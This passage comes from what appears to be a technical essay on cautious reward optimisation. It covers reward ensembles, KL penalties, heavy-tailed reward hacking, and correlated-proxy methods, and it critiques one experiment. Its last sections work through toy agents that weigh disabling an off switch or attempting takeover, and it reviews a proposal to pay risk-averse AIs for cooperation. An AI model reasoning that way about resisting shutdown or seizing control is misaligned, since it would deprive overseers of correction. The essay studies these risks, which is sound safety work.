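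A single ensemble member that gives the action a very low score can be enough to prevent this. If one member in a thousand scored the action −100, its effective reward would be −31 at θ = 10. The protection depends on at least one member penalising the bad action, and a small ensemble can easily lack such a member. If one in five of the reward models that a developer might train would give a response a low score, an ensemble of five would contain none of them 33 per cent of the time, and an ensemble of ten 11 per cent of the time.

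Adding members to an ensemble does not remove an error they all share. Suppose each member's score equals the true reward plus a shared error with a standard deviation of 2 and the member's own error with a standard deviation of 1. If an agent uses one member's scores to pick the highest-scoring of 100 equally good responses, it will overestimate the reward of its choice by 5.6 on average. If it uses the mean score of infinitely many members, it will still overestimate by 5.0. The spread between members reflects only their own errors, so it captures a fifth of the total error variance.

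An ensemble also tends to be overconfident far from the training data, where the agent most needs accurate uncertainty estimates. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that optimisation can take the policy there, and that all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They find that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses.

The size of the spread is also unreliable. Hahami and colleagues report that with five members, the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71 per cent. They add that the usual training data do not distinguish a response that people would prefer 51 per cent of the time from one they would prefer 99 per cent of the time. Asking raters how confident they are would help with this, but confidently wrong raters would still mislead every member.

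*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes penalising unfamiliar responses directly, without relying on disagreement between reward models. The method subtracts a learned penalty that is small for typical responses and large for atypical ones. The action scored 12 might then no longer be chosen, even though every reward model scores it highly. In the human ratings that Zou and colleagues gathered, this method averaged 7.82, compared with 7.56 for picking the response with the highest average reward. It fails if the harmful response looks typical, and it also penalises responses that are unusual because they are better.

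### What caution costs when the reward was right

Suppose the agent can choose between the earlier response, which eight members score 2 and two score −1, and a bland alternative that all ten score 0.5. At θ = 1 the cautious agent takes the alternative, because 0.5 is more than the 0.43 it assigns to the earlier response. This loses 1.5 if the eight are right and gains 1.5 if the two are right, so it raises the average reward only if the two are right more than half the time. Since they are two of ten members, a simple count gives them a one in five chance of being right. If that estimate is accurate, the cautious choice lowers the average reward by 0.9.

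The experiments show the same trade-off on a smaller scale. When Zou and colleagues used reward models instead of people to judge responses, their basic method lowered the average reward from 4.53 to 4.46 in one test and from 4.52 to 4.25 in another. In Eisenstein's tests, the conservative rules did slightly better than the mean only with the smaller reward models on the summarisation task, where the individual scores may have been noisier.

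A designer can justify this loss if the errors that dissenters catch are much worse than the rewards the agent gives up. In the example, the possible gain and loss are equal. But if the two dissenters had scored the response −100, avoiding it would be better on average whenever their chance of being right was above 1.5 per cent.

### Pessimism with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, obtain a guarantee against unfamiliar disasters by giving the agent a very broad set of hypotheses and someone to ask. The agent has a prior over world-models that predict both observations and rewards, and it updates this prior by Bayes' rule. At each step it selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches β. It then plans for the worst of these models, without the relative-entropy penalty that the entropic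 formula uses.

Such an agent would seldom try anything new, so it can let a mentor decide instead, such as a person or a policy already known to be safe. It estimates how well the mentor would do by sampling one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs. It defers to the mentor if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero.

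Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's and that the probability that it asks for help approaches zero. They also prove that, for any event in a chosen class, a high enough β makes the agent very unlikely ever to be the first to cause it. The designers don't have to name the event or know that it is bad.

A simplified version of the argument shows where this protection comes from. For any event that has never happened, the agent's hypotheses include a model that matches the true one until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward for ever. As with the machine that had only run at low speed, past data cannot favour the true model over the pessimistic one. If β is high enough for the agent to keep the pessimistic model, causing the event has a very low worst-case value. Unlike the reward ensembles, the agent's hypotheses therefore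 include a pessimistic model for every untried action.

The guarantee requires extreme caution. If the pessimistic model starts with a probability of one in a million, the agent needs a β of about 0.99999999 to be 99 per cent sure of never dropping it. With such a β, it also keeps pessimistic models of many harmless or valuable events, and it has to wait for the mentor to cause each one first. The guarantee also requires the true world-model to be among the hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter can meet this condition by including every computable model, but no real computer could then do the calculation, and they leave practical approximations to future work.

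The protection also ends once there is a precedent. If nobody has ever taken the action that scores 12 and is really worth −100, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to take it. But if the mentor once took it by mistake and the agent observed a reward of 12, the agent stops giving weight to the models that predicted zero. It then has evidence that the action is good, and it is guaranteed to match the mentor only in observed reward.

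## Penalties for leaving a reference policy as protection against reward errors

Cohen and Hutter's agent stays safe by deferring to a mentor before it tries anything new. Developers of language models use a cheaper safeguard, the policy penalty. They train a policy π to maximise

E_π[r] − τ KL(π‖π0),

where r is the proxy reward and π0 is the reference policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as the most common way to keep a proxy reward accurate, but notes that it also limits how much the policy can learn.

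The penalty is defined only in terms of the policy's behaviour, but applying it is exactly equivalent to allowing for uncertainty about the reward, much as using exponential utility is exactly equivalent to allowing for uncertainty about probabilities.

### An adversary who alters the reward

Suppose an adversary lowers the reward of each action a by Δr(a), where a negative Δr(a) is a rise. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that the penalised objective equals the policy's average reward after the worst change that satisfies

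Σ π0(a) exp(Δr(a)/τ) ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over the actions. To see why, take any permitted change. Jensen's inequality gives

Σ π(a) log[π0(a) exp(Δr(a)/τ)/π(a)] ≤ log Σ π0(a) exp(Δr(a)/τ) ≤ 0.

The left-hand side is E_π[Δr]/τ − KL(π‖π0), so the average cut, E_π[Δr], can't exceed τ KL(π‖π0). The adversary achieves exactly this cut with

Δr(a) = τ log[π(a)/π0(a)].

This change is permitted because each term of the sum is then π(a), and the policy's probabilities add up to one. The adversary lowers the reward of actions the policy takes more often than the reference policy does and raises the reward of the others. Under any permitted change, the policy's average reward is at least its penalised objective.

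The best policy under the penalty takes each action with probability proportional to π0(a) exp(r(a)/τ). The worst change to the reward against this policy leaves every action with the same reward, τ log E_π0[exp(r/τ)]. This value is also the risk-seeking certainty equivalent of the reward that the reference policy would earn. Here the agent acts as the helper in that formula, because it actually can change the probabilities of its actions.

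A risk-averse agent faces a different adversary, one who changes the probabilities of an action's outcomes but not the rewards. In the earlier choice between a certain reward of 5 and option B, if the reference policy picks each half the time and τ = 1, the best policy picks B with probability 0.88, just as it would if B gave a certain reward of 7. The chance of losing 20 affects this policy only through B's average reward. A developer who wants the agent to be cautious about both the world and the reward therefore needs θ as well as τ.

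### Two actions worth 1.1 and 0.8

Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the result with two actions worth 1.1 and 0.8 and a reference policy that takes each half the time. At τ = 0.1, the best policy takes the better action with probability 0.95. The worst permitted change lowers that action's reward by 0.064 and raises the other's by 0.236, so both are worth 1.036.

| τ | Probability of the better action | Worst cut to its reward | Rise in the other action's reward | Largest cut under any policy |
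|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | over 0.999 | 0.007 | 0.293 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.064 | 0.236 | 0.069 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.139 | 0.161 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.149 | 0.151 | 6.93 |

The protection is small, and the limit permits a cut in one action's reward only if another action's reward rises. At τ = 0.1, even lowering the better action's reward by 0.06 and leaving the other unchanged breaks the limit, because it makes the sum 1.41. When a change breaks the limit, the guaranteed average falls by τ times the logarithm of the sum, which is 0.034 here.

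A stronger penalty gives only limited extra protection. As τ grows, the worst cut approaches 0.15 but never exceeds it, which is the difference between 1.1 and the reference policy's average reward of 0.95. The same limit holds in general for the best policy, because the common reward that the adversary leaves is never below the reference policy's average. The penalty therefore protects the agent against the possibility that a favoured action is no better than what the reference policy usually does, but not against the possibility that the action is much worse.

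### The ceiling on insured errors

The limit on the adversary also caps the cut to any single action, whatever policy the agent follows. Every term in the sum is positive, so none can exceed one. Hence π0(a) exp(Δr(a)/τ) ≤ 1, and

Δr(a) ≤ τ log[1/π0(a)].

In the example the ceiling is 0.069. It rises only logarithmically as actions become rarer. If the reference policy takes an action one time in a billion, the ceiling at τ = 0.1 is 2.07.

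The discussion of reward ensembles included an action that every model scored 12 but whose true value was −100. Suppose the reference policy takes this action one time in a billion, and that every other action it takes has a score and a true value of 10. At τ = 0.1, the penalty protects against at most 2.07 of the 112-point error. The best policy under the penalty takes the action with probability 0.33, and its true average value is −26, compared with 10 for the reference policy.

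At τ = 0.2, however, the policy takes the action only about 22 times in a million, and its true average is 9.998. So the penalty can protect well by keeping the action rare. The action becomes likely only when its advantage in score approaches τ log[1/π0(a)], which is the same ceiling as before. The policy does not depend on the true harm. If the action were worth −1 million instead of −100, the policy at τ = 0.2 would be the same, and its true average would be −12.

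The penalty does not help choose between two responses that the reference policy is equally likely to write. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that the proxy reward alone then decides their relative probabilities. If the worse response has a proxy reward 0.3 higher, the best policy at τ = 0.1 writes it 20 times as often as the better one.

For language models, the ceiling for a single response can overstate the protection. Any particular long response is extremely unlikely, so its ceiling is high, but reward models tend to make the same mistake about many responses at once, such as overrating every answer that comes as a list. The relevant ceiling then depends on the probability of the whole group. If the reference policy writes lists 8 per cent of the time, the adversary can cut the reward of all lists together by at most 0.25 at τ = 0.1.

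### Earlier and parallel proofs

Several researchers proved parts of this link before Brekelmans and colleagues, who summarize those results. Ortega and Lee (2014) studied a single decision with a relative-entropy penalty and showed that the adversary leaves the agent indifferent among its actions. Husain and colleagues (2021) extended the link to many steps and to any convex penalty, and expressed the adversary's reward changes in terms of state values. Derman and colleagues (2021) instead started from a set of possible rewards and derived the penalty that protects against that set. Their approach suits a designer who can say in advance which reward errors to protect against.

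Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, studied agents that receive a bonus for acting randomly, proportional to their policy's entropy. They proved that the objective with the bonus equals the worst average reward over a certain set of reward functions. They also proved a guarantee against changes in how the world responds to actions, but only if the agent trains on a more pessimistic reward, which involves the logarithm of the original reward and the randomness of the next state. In one experiment, a robot pushed a puck to a goal, and the experimenters then placed an obstacle in the way. The agent with the bonus had learned many routes and often got round the obstacle, while the ordinary agent always used the same route and almost always hit it.

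Eysenbach and Levine wrote that such an agent is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on. Brekelmans and colleagues attribute this odd conclusion to using entropy instead of relative entropy. For the two actions above, an entropy bonus and a penalty for leaving the uniform policy lead to the same behaviour, but the objectives differ by τ log 2. With the bonus, the objective is 1.105, which no policy can guarantee because the better action is worth only 1.1. With the penalty, it is 1.036, which the policy earns under the original reward.

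In a task with many steps, the adversary faces the same limit in every state. Brekelmans and colleagues show this in a small grid where an agent earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. When the agent is next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for stepping towards it and raises the reward for stepping towards the water.

### When the reward errors have heavy tails

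The examples so far have had a few fixed scores, but if the proxy can occasionally be wrong by an enormous amount, the penalty may not restrain the policy at all. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this depends on whether the scores have a heavy tail. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential, so that exp(sx) times this probability grows without limit for every positive s.

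The argument considers a policy that scores above a threshold t with probability c/t and otherwise follows the reference policy. Since those scores are all at least t, this adds about c or more to the average score. With c = 10, we can compare a power law, where the reference policy's score exceeds x with probability 1/x³, with an exponential distribution, where that probability is exp(−x).

| Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | Relative entropy, power law | Relative entropy, exponential | Pearson χ², power law |
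|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 | 100,000 |
| 1 million | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 100 million |

Under the exponential distribution, raising the average score by 10 always requires about 10 units of relative entropy. Under the power law, the required relative entropy shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. The policy can therefore achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost no penalty, whatever the value of τ. The penalised objective has no maximum, just as a risk-averse agent's power-law losses had no finite certainty equivalent.

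If the true value of responses is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference policy must have almost the same average true value. The proxy reward then goes to infinity while the true value barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The name overstates the result, which is that the policy fails to improve on the reference policy. But the theorem applies to any heavy-tailed quantity, including harm. If the harm from the reference policy's rare mistakes is heavy-tailed, a small relative entropy does not limit the average harm a new policy can do.

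The penalty works under more favourable conditions. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without limit.

Independence is the doubtful condition. They give an example in which the error averages zero at every true value but is large only for middling responses. Suppose true values follow a standard normal distribution, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true value is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The highest scores then come almost entirely from middling responses with large positive errors, so selecting for a high score never raises the true value much above 1.

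To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 responses from a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, though one for random sequences was ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best sequence 1 per cent of the time would be 13.35 units of relative entropy from the chat model, and would raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

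This suggests that the errors of these models are light-tailed, although the search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. However, other researchers had found that optimising small reward models eventually lowers true quality, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on the true value, and conclude that the penalty alone cannot explain why current training works.

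A developer can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but the cap may introduce another error. Kwa and colleagues mention a trading agent whose profits really are heavy-tailed. If the developer clips them, the agent has no incentive to pursue gains or avoid losses beyond the limits.

### Replacing relative entropy

Another approach is to change the penalty. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) limit the Rényi divergence from the reference policy, which is stricter about rare responses. They prove that the average proxy reward then stays below a finite bound for a broad family of heavy tails that fall at least as fast as exp(−xᵏ) for some positive k.

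Their family leaves out power laws, but a short argument covers many of those. The gain in average score over the reference policy is the covariance, under the reference policy, between the score and the likelihood ratio π/π0. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

E_π[r] − E_π0[r] ≤ σ √χ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the score and χ² is the Pearson divergence of π from π0. (The Rényi divergence of order 2 is an increasing function of χ².) A limit on χ² therefore bounds the proxy reward whenever its variance is finite. The last column of the table shows the difference. As the threshold rises and the relative entropy vanishes, χ² grows from 10,000 to 100 million.

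Under a Rényi limit of order 2, the best policy gives each response a weight proportional to how far its score exceeds some cut-off, and gives zero weight to responses below it. A response 10 points above the cut-off gets ten times the weight of a response 1 point above it, compared with about 8,100 times under the relative-entropy penalty with τ = 1.

Zhang and colleagues report that higher-order Rényi limits reduced extreme scores and kept the proxy reward closer to a trusted reward than relative entropy limits did, in experiments with heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on reward models. They had to create the heavy tails because common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. Their theorem limits how far the proxy reward can rise, but a policy with a modest proxy reward can still be worse than the reference policy. A guarantee about the true reward needs some assumption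 that connects the true reward to the proxy.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) assume that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation, ρ, over the state-action pairs that the reference policy produces. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the reference policy. To prevent it, they subtract a penalty of σ√(1 − ρ²) √χ² from the policy's average proxy reward. Here σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy, and χ² measures how much the two policies differ in how often they visit each state-action pair. They call the method occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO).

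Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead plan for the worst true reward that has the required correlation. The solution follows from splitting the true reward into two parts. Rescale the proxy so that under the reference policy it has mean zero and standard deviation one, and call it P. Rescale the true reward in the same way. It then equals ρP plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with P. The adversary chooses the remainder to be as low as possible wherever the new policy goes more often than the reference policy, apart from the shift that P already accounts for. This gives a worst-case average of

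ρ E_π[P] − √(1 − ρ²) √(χ² − E_π[P]²).

The reference policy's average is zero on this scale, so the formula is a lower bound on how much the new policy improves on it. The bound is positive when E_π[P]² is more than (1 − ρ²)χ². With a correlation of 0.9, an improvement is guaranteed as long as changes that do not raise the proxy account for less than 81 per cent of the new policy's χ². With a correlation of 0.4, the limit is 16 per cent.

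This adversary can choose far larger errors than the one behind the relative-entropy penalty. The action from the earlier example, which the reference policy takes one time in a billion, contributes so little to the variance that its true reward could be about 30,000 standard deviations below the average without breaking the assumption. The corresponding ceiling under relative entropy was 2.07 at τ = 0.1.

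The correlation does not constrain the true reward in situations the reference policy never visits. The worst case is therefore unlimited for policies that reach those situations, and the bound holds only for policies that avoid them. An algorithm can't easily enforce this, because it has to estimate from samples how often each policy visits each situation. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO still reached situations the reference policy never visits, and attributed this to too little training of the network that makes the estimates.

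They tested both methods with five random seeds in each of five simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to a pandemic, managing blood glucose, watering tomatoes in a grid, and training a language model with a small reward model as the proxy and a much larger one as the true reward. The next table gives the true reward on each task's own scale and the worst-case average in standard deviations of the reference policy's reward.

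| Task | True reward: reference policy | True reward: ORPO | True reward: max–min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: max–min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

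The max–min method had a better worst case than ORPO in every task, though a version of ORPO with a better-trained estimator had a better worst case than both on the tomato task, at −1.09. The max–min method also beat the reference policy's true reward in all five tasks, while ORPO fell below it in the pandemic task. But ORPO earned more true reward than the max–min method in three tasks. In the language-model task, a reward ensemble reached 16.12, less than either method.

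The worst-case figures are all negative, even though they exclude visits to places the reference policy never went. The bound therefore did not guarantee an improvement in any of the tasks, although the max–min policies did improve in all of them. A policy that copied the reference policy would have a worst case of exactly zero, so all the trained policies did worse than a copy on the quantity they were supposed to maximise. The results are better evidence that the new penalty is a useful training signal than that the algorithm maximises the worst case.

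Liu and colleagues also tried restricting the true reward to a weighted sum of known features. This raised the worst case above zero in the two tasks they tried it on, to 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. When they let the adversary use the features of the true reward, including some that were unknown during training, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

The method is sensitive to the assumed correlation. Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 in four of the tasks. In 23 of the 36 cases, the max–min policy earned less true reward than the reference policy, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw's definition. In the traffic task, only correlations of 0.3 and 0.4 gave an improvement. Choosing the correlation by its worst-case result, which doesn't require knowing the true reward, avoided the bad settings here. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a principled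 way to choose the correlation, and suggest estimating it from a sample of cases where the true reward is available.

### Can a stronger penalty cause more reward hacking?

One recent experiment appears to show that staying close to a reference policy can backfire later. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on human preferences with direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model but has a penalty equivalent to τ. They used three penalty strengths, 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, and then trained each version further to maximise the scores of three small reward models. They measured each version's true performance by its accuracy on school mathematics problems.

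They divided the proxy reward and the accuracy by their starting values and measured damage as the sum of the positive differences between the two over the run. The damage rose with the strength of the earlier penalty, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8. They conclude that developers should calibrate conservatism instead of maximising it.

The evidence for this is weak. The experiment had three settings, one family of models and one task, and three numbers fall in a given order by chance one time in six. The difference between proxy and accuracy was also negative for most of the run, meaning that accuracy rose more than the proxy relative to where each began. This is the opposite of reward hacking, and the damage measure excludes these periods.

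In the run with the weakest penalty, the difference fell as low as −3 million. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so a ratio of that size suggests that a starting value was almost zero. If the model got no answers right in the first batch, the formula would divide by about 0.00000012, and a later accuracy of 36 per cent would produce a difference of this size. The damage figures may therefore reflect the starting values more than what the models learned.

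There are also problems with Sahoo and colleagues' argument that a strong penalty makes the model's responses less varied, and so easier to push towards the reward models' mistakes. The three versions had nearly the same entropy, 0.81 to 0.82, and the paper's proof shows entropy rising with the penalty, which contradicts the proposition it is meant to support. Sahoo and colleagues also estimated the best penalty strength, 1.08, by fitting a curve with three parameters to the three damage figures. Such a curve can pass through any three rising points that bend upwards, and they acknowledge that the perfect fit is not evidence for the shape of the curve.

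The design also makes it hard to separate the effects of the two stages. The versions with a stronger penalty in the early stage had a stronger one in the later stage too, so either penalty could have caused the damage.

There is still good reason not to expect an early penalty to protect later training, because the guarantee covers a particular policy, reward and reference policy. In this experiment, as is common, the later stage used the newly trained model as its reference policy, which changes the ceiling and how easily each action can become likely. Suppose the first stage raises the probability of a harmful action from one in a billion to one in a thousand. At τ = 0.1, the action originally needed a score advantage of about 2.07 to become likely, but with the new reference policy it needs only about 0.69.

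## Risk aversion in an agent whose goal is wrong

The CoinRun agent had learned to run right instead of toward the coin, and greater caution would only have made it run right more carefully. Risk aversion steers an agent away from outcomes that are bad by its own standard. If its goal is wrong, those outcomes may include people correcting it or switching it off.

### An agent with an off switch

Two invented examples show that risk aversion can make an agent with the wrong goal either more or less dangerous. In the first, the agent believes that if it keeps working, there is a 0.9 probability that its operators will leave it running, which it values at 10, and a 0.1 probability that they will switch it off, which it values at 0. It could instead disable the off switch, which would guarantee that it keeps running but take some effort, so it values this option at 8.5.

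A risk-neutral agent leaves the off switch alone, because that is worth 9 on average and disabling the switch is worth 8.5. A risk-averse agent with θ = 5 values leaving the switch alone at only 7.53, so it disables it. It acts as if its operators would switch it off with probability 0.45. The agent begins to prefer disabling the switch when θ falls to about 11.

This example assumes that disabling the switch always works. If a failed attempt leaves the agent with 0, a 5 per cent chance of failure is enough to make the agent with θ = 5 leave the switch alone again.

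In the second example, the agent can resist by trying to disable the switch. With probability 0.8 it succeeds, is free to pursue its goal, and gets 12. Otherwise it gets 0. Resistance now averages 9.6, so the risk-neutral agent resists. The risk-averse agent with θ = 5 values resistance at 6.50, less than the 7.53 from carrying on, so it leaves the switch alone.

The agent has the same goal and the same θ in both examples. A cautious agent favours whichever option is less likely to end badly for its goal, whether or not that option is obedience. Anyone who wants to use risk aversion as a safeguard therefore has to make obedience the safer option for the agent's goal.

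### Paying for cooperation

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes that developers train AI systems to have exponential utility over the resources they control, such as money and computing time. Developers would also pay the systems for their work and, after some vetting, let them spend the money as they like. A system that wanted paperclips could buy a few, and it would lose this income if it tried to take over the world and failed. Developers would still try to give the system the right goal, and the proposal is a fallback in case they fail.

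The main example uses α = 0.01 per dollar, or θ = $100. The agent thinks that an attempted takeover has a 50 per cent chance of success and that failure would leave it with nothing. If it cooperates, it thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that the developer will really pay the promised sum, x. Exponential utility is 0 for no money and approaches 1 for unlimited money, so the attempt has an expected utility of 0.5 however large the prize. The agent cooperates if

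0.51 × [1 − exp(−x/100)] > 0.5, that is, if x > 100 log 51 = 393.18.

Thornley and MacAskill say the risk-averse agent would want about $394, while a risk-neutral agent facing the same odds would want 98 per cent of the universe's resources. The $394 is a present value, so if the agent discounts future income at 10 per cent a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day is enough.

More generally, if a is the agent's probability of payment and s its probability of a successful takeover, the payment must exceed θ log[a/(a − s)].

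| Chance that takeover succeeds | Chance that the developer pays | Payment needed at θ = $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | $22 |
| 50% | 99% | $70 |
| 50% | 51% | $393 |
| 99% | 99.9% | $471 |
| 99% | 99% or less | no sum is enough |

The payment is proportional to θ. At θ = $1 million (α = 0.000001), the $394 becomes about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. This agent is almost risk-neutral about everyday sums, so it values an even chance of $2,001 at only 50 cents less than the gamble's average payoff. Thornley and MacAskill think the higher wage could still be worthwhile, because a day's work by a superintelligent system would be worth far more. A developer could therefore miss the intended θ by a factor of thousands and still afford the payments.

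Exponential utility has an upper limit, so no prize is large enough to outweigh a sufficiently high chance of ending up with nothing. It also makes an agent's choices independent of its existing wealth, so the agent does not take bigger risks as it saves its wages, and trainers can tell which choice is correct without knowing how much the agent owns or expects to earn.

### The same caution as doubt

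The payments are small because the agent acts as if takeover will almost surely fail, even though it still estimates the chance of success at 50 per cent. At θ = $100, it values a 50 per cent chance of an unlimited prize at −100 log 0.5, or about $69. The imagined adversary can reduce the chance of success from one half to almost nothing with 0.69 units of relative entropy. The adversary's penalty for this is about $69, which is trivial compared with the prize it takes away.

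The agent is nearly as pessimistic about being paid by the developer. The adversary reduces the chance of receiving the $394 from 51 to 2 per cent, which lowers the offer's value to about $69 as well. Raising the payment hardly helps, because even an unlimited payment with a 51 per cent chance is worth only $71. For very large prizes, the certainty equivalent approaches θ log(1/f), where f is the chance of getting nothing, so when both options offer large sums the agent picks the one with the smaller f.

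A preference for safe payments and doubt about takeover lead the agent to the same choice today, but the doubt may not last as long. If the agent is cautious because it doubts its own forecasts, a long run of accurate forecasts should make it less cautious, just as more data justified a larger θ in the detection tests. The agent would then become bolder as it became more capable. This kind of safeguard therefore needs a fixed preference for safe payments. Training on lotteries with stated odds should encourage that preference, since the agent has little to doubt about such lotteries.

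### What the bargain requires

A payment deters the agent from attempting a takeover only if the agent thinks the payment is more likely than a successful takeover. If it is certain to receive $800, an agent with θ = $100 attempts a takeover only when it puts its chance of success above 99.97 per cent. If it thinks the payment is 99 per cent likely, the threshold falls to 98.97 per cent. A larger payment cannot raise the threshold above 99 per cent unless the agent also becomes more confident that it will be paid.

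Thornley and MacAskill accept that an extremely powerful system could be more confident of taking over than of humans keeping any promise to it. They direct their proposal at earlier systems, which may suspect that an apparent opportunity to take over is a test or that someone is watching. Developers could pay these systems to reveal their real goals or to help with safety research. In one example, an agent with θ = $100 would accept $1.99 to do a task that lowers its chance of a successful takeover from 50 to 49 per cent. A risk-neutral agent would want almost 2 per cent of the universe for the same task.

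It is hard for developers to establish trust with a model because they control nearly everything it sees. Developers and users are also likely to make fake offers to models, which makes genuine ones less believable. Thornley and MacAskill recommend that developers pay what they offer, keep a public record of these payments, and set aside channels in which they never make false offers. A charitable trust with a legal duty to fulfil reasonable requests from AI systems would be a stronger commitment. Small payments also help, because a developer can build up a record of paying sums like $394, which it couldn't do for a payment as large as half the universe.

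The agent must also be risk-averse about the right quantity. A developer could save money by paying in points, but an agent that is cautious about points may still be risk-neutral about paperclips, and paying it in points would not stop it from seizing a factory. Money is useful for almost any goal, and Thornley and MacAskill argue that caution about money must therefore extend to the goal itself. An agent will be risk-neutral about money if it wants as many paperclips as possible on average, knows that each dollar buys the same number, and acts on this knowledge. Training it to be risk-averse about money must change its goal, its beliefs or its rationality, and they conjecture that the goal will change, because false beliefs or irrational behaviour would hurt its performance elsewhere in training.

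However, the agent could pass the training with a smaller change, by learning to choose cautiously whenever someone offers it a list of lotteries and otherwise behaving as before. This is irrational by the argument's strict standard, but it would do little harm to the agent's performance on its other tasks.

Finally, too much risk aversion makes petty theft attractive. Suppose the agent can either steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success or cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394. At θ = $100, it values the theft at $9.89 and cooperation at $69, so it cooperates. At θ = $10, it is more risk-averse and values the theft at $9.83 and cooperation at $7.13, so it steals. It switches from cooperation to theft when θ falls below about $14.

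### Agents that manage other people's money

Thornley and MacAskill argue that such a timid agent could still run a company or a large research programme, because it is risk-averse only about its own resources and a suitable pay scheme can give it any attitude to risk with its employer's. They compare it to a hedge fund trader, whose bonuses encourage nearly risk-neutral trading with the fund's money.

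For example, suppose a company's profit will be y billion dollars, with y between 0 and 1, and the company pays an agent with θ = $100 a fee of −100 log(1 − 0.98y) dollars. The agent's utility is then 0.98y, so it is risk-neutral about profit. The agent earns $67 if the profit is $500 million and $391 if it is $1 billion.

This works only if the company knows θ. If θ is really $200, the same scheme makes the agent reckless enough to turn down a sure profit of $680 million for an even chance of $1 billion. If θ is really $50, the agent will give up that chance for a sure $300 million. A wide range of θ discourages takeover, but the company needs to know θ much more precisely if the agent makes large decisions for others.

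The company also has to be able to measure what it is paying for, which is hard with safety research because a bad plan may look sound for years. Thornley and MacAskill suggest audits, debates between different AI systems, and payment after the results are known. In their example, delaying payment by five years raises the $394 to about $633 at a 10 per cent discount rate.

### Bribes, threats and catastrophes

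If a developer can buy an agent's loyalty for $394, an outsider might try to buy it too. Thornley and MacAskill answer that the agent cares much more about whether an offer is credible than about its size. It would choose a developer's offer of $394 with a 51 per cent chance of delivery over an outsider's offer of the whole universe with a 50 per cent chance. The developer can build a public record of paying, and the outsider's offer might be a trap.

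This works well against bribes, but threats are harder to handle because exponential utility has no lower limit. At θ = $100, an agent would pay $177 to remove a one-in-100-million chance of losing $2,000, and about $3,160 to remove the same chance of losing $5,000. A large enough threat can therefore work with almost no credibility. Even if the agent has little money to lose, someone could threaten whatever it ultimately cares about.

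The same sensitivity could give an agent a reason to take over, since controlling the world might let it prevent disasters. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the agent also cares a great deal about softening a disaster, and that its wages let it do so. They add an independent 20 per cent chance of catastrophe to the main example. A takeover attempt reduces this to 10 per cent, because a successful takeover prevents the catastrophe. Cooperation leaves it at 20 per cent, but in 10.2 of those 20 percentage points the agent has received its $394 and can spend it on its goal. In those cases, the money reduces the weight of the catastrophe in the agent's calculation to about a fiftieth, so the agent narrowly prefers to cooperate.

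The reply is correct for these numbers, but only if the agent can spend its wages usefully during a catastrophe. Thornley and MacAskill also concede that a risk-averse agent may refuse instructions that increase the risk of catastrophe. One that cared only about human welfare might even try to wipe out humanity to rule out a tiny chance of a worse fate. They advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with an unconstrained goal of maximising welfare.

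Thornley and MacAskill see nothing that would push an intelligent agent to reason its way out of preferring $394 to the universe. Exponential utility satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, so the agent is safe from Dutch books. The certainty equivalents of independent gambles also add up under exponential utility, so an agent that rejects one gamble will reject a thousand independent copies of it.

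### Caution learned on small gambles

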